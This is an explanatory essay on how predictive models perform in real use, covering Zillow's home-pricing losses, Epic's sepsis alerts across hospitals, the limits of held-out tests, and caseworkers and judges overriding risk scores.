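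iBuyers seem to have understood this. In data from 2013 to 2018, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult*, found that they earned a spread of 5% and chose markets where houses sell quickly and automated valuations have small errors. A simple formula based on the features of a house explained their prices well. Matvos told the radio reporters Vanek Smith and Ma that iBuyers concentrated on standardized houses, in places such as Phoenix, Atlanta and Las Vegas. Buchak and colleagues concluded that quick offers miss features that are hard to put into an algorithm, which leads to adverse selection. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, add that a quick sale leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the buyer relies on what the seller reports.

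Adverse selection can also work over time. Suppose a model lags behind the market, so its offers are 3% too low while prices are climbing and 3% too high once the climb slows. The company makes the same number of offers in each period, but 1,000 owners accept in the first and 3,000 in the second. The errors in its offers average out to zero, but it pays an average of 1.5% too much for the houses it buys.

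Nobody outside Zillow can tell how much of its loss came from adverse selection. Barton spoke only of the market forecast. Zillow could have measured the effect by comparing the model's errors on the houses it bought with those on houses whose owners refused its offer and sold to someone else. Stanford GSB reports that Amit Seru, who wrote the paper with Buchak and Matvos, was not surprised that the business failed. The three had published a first version in December 2020, almost a year before the business closed.

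### What the pricing analysts did

Pricing analysts could protect Zillow from adverse selection because they could spot problems in photographs of a house, such as a motorway behind the garden. They probably could not protect it from a turn in the market, because they were no better placed than a model to predict prices six months ahead.

Most of what is public about the analysts' role in Zillow's pricing comes from a lawsuit by shareholders, who allege that the company misled them about how it set prices. According to the *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), Zillow at first based its offers on an algorithm and on input from specialized analysts. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an earlier order in the same case, describes how Zillow began in February 2021 to use the Zestimate itself as its initial offer in some markets, with no pricing expert involved.

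The shareholders allege that Zillow then launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its competitors. As part of it, Zillow added "overlays", or increases on top of the algorithm's prices. These were 4–8%, according to a summary by the legal database Midpage (2022). An overlay is an override that managers apply across many houses, unlike the case-by-case overrides that researchers have studied among caseworkers and judges. There seems to be no public record of a formal limit on how far an individual analyst could move a price.

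Both court orders draw on the shareholders' allegations, and neither decides whether they are true. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) also alleges that employees repeatedly raised concerns about overpaying. Claims about what people said inside the company rest on former employees' accounts, and nobody can check them against Zillow's published figures.

### Forecasting, growth or repairs?

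When Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October 2021, it blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Builders were scarce, but the delays cost too little to explain the loss. Holding and financing a house cost Zillow about $61 a day, so two extra months would have cost about $3,700, compared with a write-down of about $31,000 per house. Delays also leave a company exposed to price changes for longer, but the resulting loss depends on the forecast.

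Zillow may also have helped cause the shortage. The shareholders allege that it cut the scope of repairs and paid contractors less, until some refused jobs. Renovation spending per house sold did fall, from $13,772 in the third quarter of 2020 to $7,369 a year later, though Zillow may also have been buying houses in better condition.

Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* describes the alleged events behind the prices Zillow paid. Zillow wanted to trade 5,000 homes a month. In June 2021 it missed its buying targets because its algorithm underestimated how fast prices were rising, and it then deliberately offered much more than the algorithm suggested.

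In the ten-house example, a 6% overlay raises the offers of $285,000 and $315,000 to $302,100 and $333,900. All ten owners now sell, even if they insist on full value, and the average overpayment is $18,000. The company buys twice as many houses, and its total overpayment rises from $75,000 to $180,000.

The alleged overlays are also about the right size to explain the write-down. If Zillow added 4–8% to the price of every house it held in September, the overlays would account for between half and nearly all of it. The number of houses that carried an overlay is not public, so the calculation shows only that the allegation is plausible.

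Deliberate overbidding cannot be the whole explanation, though. The unexpected profits of the second quarter came from a forecast that was too low, and no overlay could have caused that. If the algorithm's prices were still too low in June, raising them was reasonable, and became a mistake only when Zillow bid more than the houses would later sell for. Most likely, Zillow's forecasts were much less accurate than its business needed, and its managers made the consequences worse by buying so many houses so quickly. The claim about the managers depends heavily on disputed allegations.

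### Opendoor five years later

Zillow kept the Zestimate and said it would develop seller services that tied up less of its money. An owner whose Zestimate is too high may be disappointed later, but can no longer sell Zillow the house at a price based on that estimate.

Opendoor, a rival iBuyer, stayed in the business, so the 2021 market did not force every iBuyer out. Its survival does not show that it had the better model. In the third quarter of 2025, Opendoor bought only 1,169 homes, and 51% of its stock was "aged", meaning slow to sell. Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) reported that this share had fallen to 10% by the first quarter of 2026. In results published in February, Opendoor (2026) had credited "more accurate pricing" and "disciplined selection" for its progress. Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) reported 149% more purchases than a year earlier.

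Opendoor lost $218 million in the next quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), although $96 million of its costs came from a one-time charge for employees' shares. The share of homes listed for more than 120 days rose from 9% to 18%. The table compares that quarter with Zillow's last full quarter before it announced the closure.

| | Zillow, third quarter of 2021 | Opendoor, third quarter of 2026 |
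|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 9,680 | 4,865 |
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 2,728 |
| Bought for each one sold | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Value of homes held | $3.76 billion | $2.57 billion |
| Write-down | $304 million | $53 million |
| Write-down as a share of cost | 7.5% | 2.0% |

Opendoor's write-down was much smaller, in dollars and relative to its inventory. Its managers blame a slower housing market, which would make the write-down mainly the result of a forecasting error. But houses also sit unsold when they have faults that the buyer's model missed, so adverse selection could cause the same rise in long-unsold homes. Opendoor expects a further adjusted operating loss of $70–85 million in the fourth quarter as it works to sell the homes it has.

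## The Epic sepsis model: one hospital alert, different results at each site

Unlike Zillow, which built its own pricing model and took the losses itself, hospitals often buy predictive models from the company that supplies their record system. Errors in these models can harm patients. One of the most widely used is a sepsis alert from Epic, which also sells the model that predicts missed appointments.

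Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality.

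Epic's model gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes from the electronic record. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two Houston emergency departments where the alert was a pop-up that interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart. The staff then decided whether to order tests or start treatment.

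Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score used in the Zurich study of missed MRI scans. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, and sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients whom the model flags. These are the same measures as precision and recall in the Dutch births contest.

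### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic built the first version, a logistic regression, on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 843 of the flagged patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Most of those 843 received timely antibiotics, and only 183 did not, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

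Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed cases, and it does not change the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

### Predicting what doctors already suspected

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained much of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and cases they missed did not count as sepsis.

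Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs. When a doctor who suspects an infection orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and the doctor learns nothing new from the resulting alert. This is label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan by discarding scores from after clinicians had begun to act. It took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign of this.

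| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the positive predictive value is no better than the base rate of 4.9%, so picking patients at random would have worked as well. Some decline is natural because fewer test results are available early in a stay. But a warning has to come early to be useful, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had begun to act before the patient met the criteria.

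The Houston departments had the same problem. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, version 1 had a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within the next six hours. Among sepsis patients who set off an alert, the median warning time was zero minutes.

The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It was lower at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

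### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, an ensemble of decision trees. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, a process Epic calls localization. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition, Sepsis-3. A patient meets it when clinicians order a culture and antibiotics, and a score of organ damage rises by at least two points at around the same time.

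Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study of version 1, also led the largest test of version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model on their own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%. They assumed that clinicians had recognized sepsis when they first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

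| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians' recognition | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

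Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. The warning times are less impressive than they look because they cover only the 60% of cases the model caught. Even among those cases, at least a quarter of the Oregon patients had no warning before clinicians recognized the sepsis.

One hospital cannot copy another's alert threshold. A threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of sepsis cases as 37 at Emory. If Michigan used 37, it would miss more than 40% of its cases.

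The figures also leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour, before their blood count was available, because version 2 is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases.

### Why most alerts are false

Of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 have sepsis. At 60% sensitivity, the model flags 25 of them and misses 16. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, is 83%, so it also flags 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 13%.

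The general formula, with p for the base rate, is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When sepsis is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct alerts even if the false alarm rate is low, because that rate applies to nearly all patients. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four sites and a specificity of 96%, but only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, so four out of five alerts were false. At Oregon's base rate of 6.4%, about half the alerts would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity.

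A false alarm may take only a few minutes of a nurse's time, but it does more harm if it leads to unnecessary antibiotics. Staff who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore the true ones. The calculation above counts each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold as an alert, and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

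### Easy and hard patients

The model performed best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The median visit was also short at both sites, about five hours compared with about 22 at Michigan. A model can easily rank a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle, so having many patients with minor complaints raises the AUROC without making the model any better at the difficult cases.

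Dutta and colleagues found a large effect of this kind at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. On the Sepsis-3 definition, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that wants the alert mainly for its wards should therefore test it there.

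### What counts as sepsis, and what counts as a forecast

Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis: the one researchers mostly use (Sepsis-3), the one Medicare's quality measure uses, and the one the CDC uses to track sepsis nationally.

| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
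| Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor and a hospital can therefore report different accuracies for the same model even if both calculate correctly. The sepsis definition with the highest AUROC does not have the highest positive predictive value, partly because so few patients meet it.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that version 1 had failed. They report no significant loss of accuracy before treatment, which holds for scores from before the first antibiotic or blood culture order. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision also rose, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too. Version 2 clearly depends less on clinicians' suspicions than version 1 did, but its inputs still include medication, and some of that dependence may remain.

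Results depend even more on whether a study evaluates patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without localization on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. For the usual method, which takes one score per patient, the study used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

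Hospital staff don't know in advance when a patient will develop sepsis, so the researchers also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting the alert for eight hours after it went off, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could suppress a later, correct one.

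The other two studies of version 2 found a much smaller drop when they evaluated individual scores, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for the next 12 hours and 0.84 for the next eight. Their hospitals had retrained the model, and their averaging methods differed, so the 0.62 figure may not apply elsewhere.

### Epic's other models, and its reply

The gap between a vendor's figures and outside tests also appears in models that predict outcomes other than sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

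| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between sites, so none of the averages is a good forecast for a particular hospital. The sepsis average is also based on less independent evidence than one would expect from 922,754 encounters, because two of the three studies tested the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods and the third supplied all nine other hospitals.

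Epic replied that the studies mostly tested its first-generation models. It added that hospitals can localize the current sepsis model and that researchers had validated it at four health systems, as TechTarget reported in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Both points are correct, but the four-system study found large differences between sites even after localization. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 of the model, while 95 used version 2.

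### Sepsis Watch

Some sepsis models do work well at new hospitals. Duke University's hospital built Sepsis Watch, a neural network, for its own emergency department. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes how the system updates each patient's risk every hour and checks every five minutes whether the patient meets the criteria for sepsis.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Although the patients were new to the model, distribution shift evidently did little to lower its accuracy.

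This does not prove that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's version 2, which had an AUROC of 0.90 in Mass General Brigham's emergency departments. All four Summa sites were also emergency departments, where sepsis is easiest to predict. False alarms would probably be common at Summa too. Sepsis Watch's positive predictive value there, averaged over all possible thresholds, was roughly 18–25%, about the same as version 2's 24% at Mass General Brigham.

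### When staff act on the alert

Clinicians' responses to a model enter the data that researchers use to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics. Suppose 10 of Michigan's 163 false alerts are for patients whose organs are failing for another reason, and the alerts lead their doctors to order both as a precaution. Researchers would then count 35 of the 188 alerts as correct instead of 25, and the positive predictive value would rise from 13% to 19% even though the model's forecasts were the same.

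Successful treatment has the opposite effect. If early antibiotics prevent organ damage in five of the 25 patients with true alerts, those patients never meet the definition. The records then show only 20 correct alerts, or 11%, so the model looks less accurate because its alerts helped patients. Retraining the model on such records can start the same cycle as the clinic's reminders for missed appointments. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns of such feedback loops.

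In the four-system study, clinicians saw the alerts throughout. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, but they found no change in the rate of sepsis when version 2 replaced version 1. Better evidence comes from Mass General Brigham and Tufts, where clinicians never saw the model's scores. The per-patient AUROCs there, 0.89 and 0.86, are in the same range as those from the four systems, so most of version 2's improvement is probably real.

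It is much less certain that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of Epic's model that suggests they might. After a hospital introduced the alert, the odds that a sepsis patient would die there fell by 44%. But the study relied on billing codes, and the campaign around the alert may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and doctors then also record sepsis in 50 mildly ill patients who all survive, mortality falls from 20% to 13% even though no lives were saved.

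### How an accurate model can do harm

A model's predictions can also become more accurate because using it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Doctors want to spare patients side effects if the treatment will do little good, so they give it only to those a model predicts will live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. Doctors therefore withhold treatment from the patients it would help most, and those patients die earlier, as the model predicted.

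Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, 100 have fast-growing ones, and all of them receive radiotherapy. After six months, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. The model therefore predicts a 60% chance of survival for the first group and 40% for the second, and the hospital stops treating anyone with less than a 50% chance. Patients with slow-growing tumours still receive radiotherapy, which makes no difference to them, and 60 still survive. Only 20 of the untreated patients with fast-growing tumours survive. The policy has caused 20 more deaths, but the model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

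A calibration check would show a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But calibration also changes when using a model improves outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for the decision.

Their proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, that patients fall into two groups, and that treatment now depends on a threshold. Sepsis care is messier, and an alert normally leads to more treatment for high-risk patients. A falling AUROC can then be a sign that treatment is working. If nobody received a treatment before and the model directs it to the patients at highest risk, successful treatment brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, so the model ranks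 patients less well. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then switch off an alert that works. It would learn more by showing the alert for a random half of patients and comparing how many die in each half.

### What a held-out test can establish

Developers usually estimate a model's accuracy by training it on some of the recorded cases and measuring its error on the rest. This works when those remaining cases are a random sample of the cases in which people will use the model. Nickel (2024) argues in *No Free Delivery Service* that, for much of the data social systems produce, such a test cannot establish how good a model is.

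Suppose a streaming service has 1,000 users and 1,000 films, which makes a million possible pairs. Users have rated 20,000 of them, mostly popular films that the service had recommended. The held-out ratings come from the same 20,000, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how accurate the predictions are for the other 980,000 pairs.

Nickel formalizes this by considering every possible world f, meaning every full set of a million ratings, that fits both the recorded ratings and the researcher's assumptions. If θ is the error that the test estimates and L(f) is the true average error in world f, the test is valid when

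P(|θ − L(f)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for a small margin ε and a small probability of failure δ. All these worlds contain the same recorded ratings, so the test gives the same θ in each of them, while L(f) can vary widely.

The result depends on three assumptions. Ratings follow a power law, meaning they are heavily concentrated on a few users and films. The model is meant to work equally well for every possible user-film pair. Finally, the researcher assumes only a little about how the world works, for example that a few underlying tastes explain all the ratings. Even then, if two tastes matter, one rating is not enough to tell where a film stands on both, and most films have very few ratings. Giving more weight to rare pairs does not solve the problem, and collecting more data in the same way is very inefficient because most new ratings are of popular films.

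The second assumption is the easiest to dispute. A streaming service may care only about films its users are likely to watch, and the held-out ratings are much more representative of those films. Nickel applies the theorem to recommendation and to answering factual questions, including by large language models. Covering everything is a more natural aim for factual questions.

The theorem does not cover a sepsis alert, because a hospital wants good forecasts for the patients it treats and can test the model on all of them. But this test still has the kind of gap that concerns Nickel, because the data depend on what people chose to record. If nobody suspects sepsis, nobody orders the culture and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 requires, and the patient counts as free of it. An alert could help patients with missed sepsis most, but ordinary records cannot show how well it detects them, however many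 there are. To find out, the hospital would have to ask doctors to review a random sample of charts, including those of patients whom nobody treated for sepsis.

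## When caseworkers and judges overrule a risk score

In many American child-protection agencies and courts, caseworkers and judges can overrule a model's risk scores. This protects people from the model's mistakes only if the caseworker or judge can tell which forecasts are wrong. They may have decisive information that the model lacks, but they may also replace a good forecast with a worse one.

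### The formula and the broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, sometimes with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a formula combines them. A prison psychologist who reads a file and judges that an inmate will reoffend is using the clinical method, while one who adds up points for age and past offences, even with pencil and paper, is using the mechanical method.

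Meehl concluded that formulas usually did at least as well as experts, and later research supported this. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) found the same in almost all of 136 comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a summary quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts were more accurate in at most 5% of studies.

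Meehl accepted that an expert can sometimes beat a formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that the professor has just broken a leg and will stay home. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include one.

Experts may see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Suppose a formula gives each of 1,000 professors a 90% chance of going to the cinema, and 900 go. Five of those who stay at home have broken legs. An expert who overrides only those five forecasts raises the number of correct predictions from 900 to 905. A second expert also overrides the forecasts for 45 professors who have a cold or a deadline, neither of which affects whether they go. Of these, 41 go and 4 stay at home, so the second expert makes only 868 correct predictions.

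An expert who reverses a formula's yes-or-no forecasts improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed forecasts were wrong. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the expert has to pick cases in which it is wrong more than five times as often as usual.

Most of the older studies compared an expert with a formula. They did not test whether an expert who sees the formula's forecast, as most caseworkers and judges now do, can improve on it.

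### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-protection hotline. Call screeners decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, and the tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. At first, it also estimated the chance of another call about the child, and screeners saw the highest score for any child in the report. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

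The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study how screeners react to wrong scores. Showing them false scores on purpose would have been unethical. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

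Screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Caseworkers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. Even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate a report that should have been mandatory as one that the tool had marked as mandatory. They were much worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the top bracket.

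Screeners could tell when a score was wrong because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's correct history in the county's database. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool showed only the score, not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that listing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the database.

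The screeners' apparent correction of faulty scores is weaker evidence of expert judgement than it first appears. A "correct" score here means the one the tool would have given with the right inputs, and that score can be wrong about the child. Screeners who read the records and paid little attention to the score would also have seemed to correct it, without noticing any fault. Later investigations give some independent support for the screeners' judgement. Among the reports they chose to investigate with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the investigators may have relied on some of the same records.

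The Allegheny data at least show how often people disagreed with the tool, which many organisations do not publish. AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* describes a program that Toronto used to predict when its beaches were safe for swimming. Its developer claimed more than 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. Officials said a person always made the final decision, but did not answer questions about how often that person had overruled the program.

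The same article criticises the Allegheny tool as biased against Black families. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool's introduction narrowed the gap between Black and white children in decisions to investigate, and in removals among the families the county investigated. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool. Both claims can be true, since a biased score may still be less biased than the decisions people made without it.

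### Trials with and without a score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed the teams a risk score for a random selection of families and hid it for the rest. Scores ran from 1 to 20, and the estimated chance that a child would enter foster care within two years ranged from under 0.5% to 48%. The score was based on past records and not on the new allegation, so the teams always had important information that the model lacked.

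Hospital visits for injuries were 29% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, at roughly 15% of children compared with 21%. The teams got better at choosing among children with similar scores. They investigated about the same share of families with and without the score, and they did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores. With the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams had less work to do piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the allegation itself.

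The best evidence on overrides comes from children with the top score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate. When the teams could not see the score, these children later suffered far more harm than average. When the teams could see it, they chose not to investigate about the same share of top-scoring children, but those children suffered much less harm. The difference in harm narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Requiring the teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, probably for little benefit.

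The effect on injuries is surprisingly large. The teams investigated about 30 in every 100 children either way, so choosing different families would have had to prevent injuries to about six of those 100. Many families came back to the teams later, though, which gave the teams more chances to act. The hospital results also come mainly from children who entered in the first year. Grimon and Mills had not planned this restriction, but the full sample gave similar results.

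The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. A clear allegation of sexual abuse, for example, requires one even if the family has no history. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom only the social workers would have investigated were no worse off without a visit. Even then, the teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference could be chance. In the abstract of their August 2025 revision, Grimon and Mills state more firmly that the teams outperformed the algorithm.

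In a second randomized trial, people did follow the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The foster placements themselves may explain part of the drop, since children who have left home are less exposed to their parents.

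Other agencies saw little change. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and did not affect decisions on higher-risk ones. The effects faded over time. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers.

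### Judging the judges when outcomes are missing

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases that person. A simple comparison of judges with an algorithm fails because the algorithm would have released some of the people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done.

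In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining those with the highest score, about 16% of cases. The judges released 54% of these defendants and detained 12% of those the algorithm recommended releasing.

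The method relies on defendants arrested at the same time and place being assigned to judges almost at random. Suppose a judge releases 80% of all defendants, and 18% of those released then miss court or are arrested again. The judge is compared with an algorithm that also releases 80%, choosing the defendants with the lowest risk scores. Matching the release rates keeps a judge from looking less skilled merely for being more lenient. No judge releases everyone in that low-risk group, so the algorithm's misconduct rate is estimated from judges who come close. If judges who release 85% of the group see 13% misconduct, those who release 90% see 14% and those who release 95% see 15%, the trend points to 16% for releasing all of them. The judge's 18% is then two percentage points worse than the algorithm's estimated rate.

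On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

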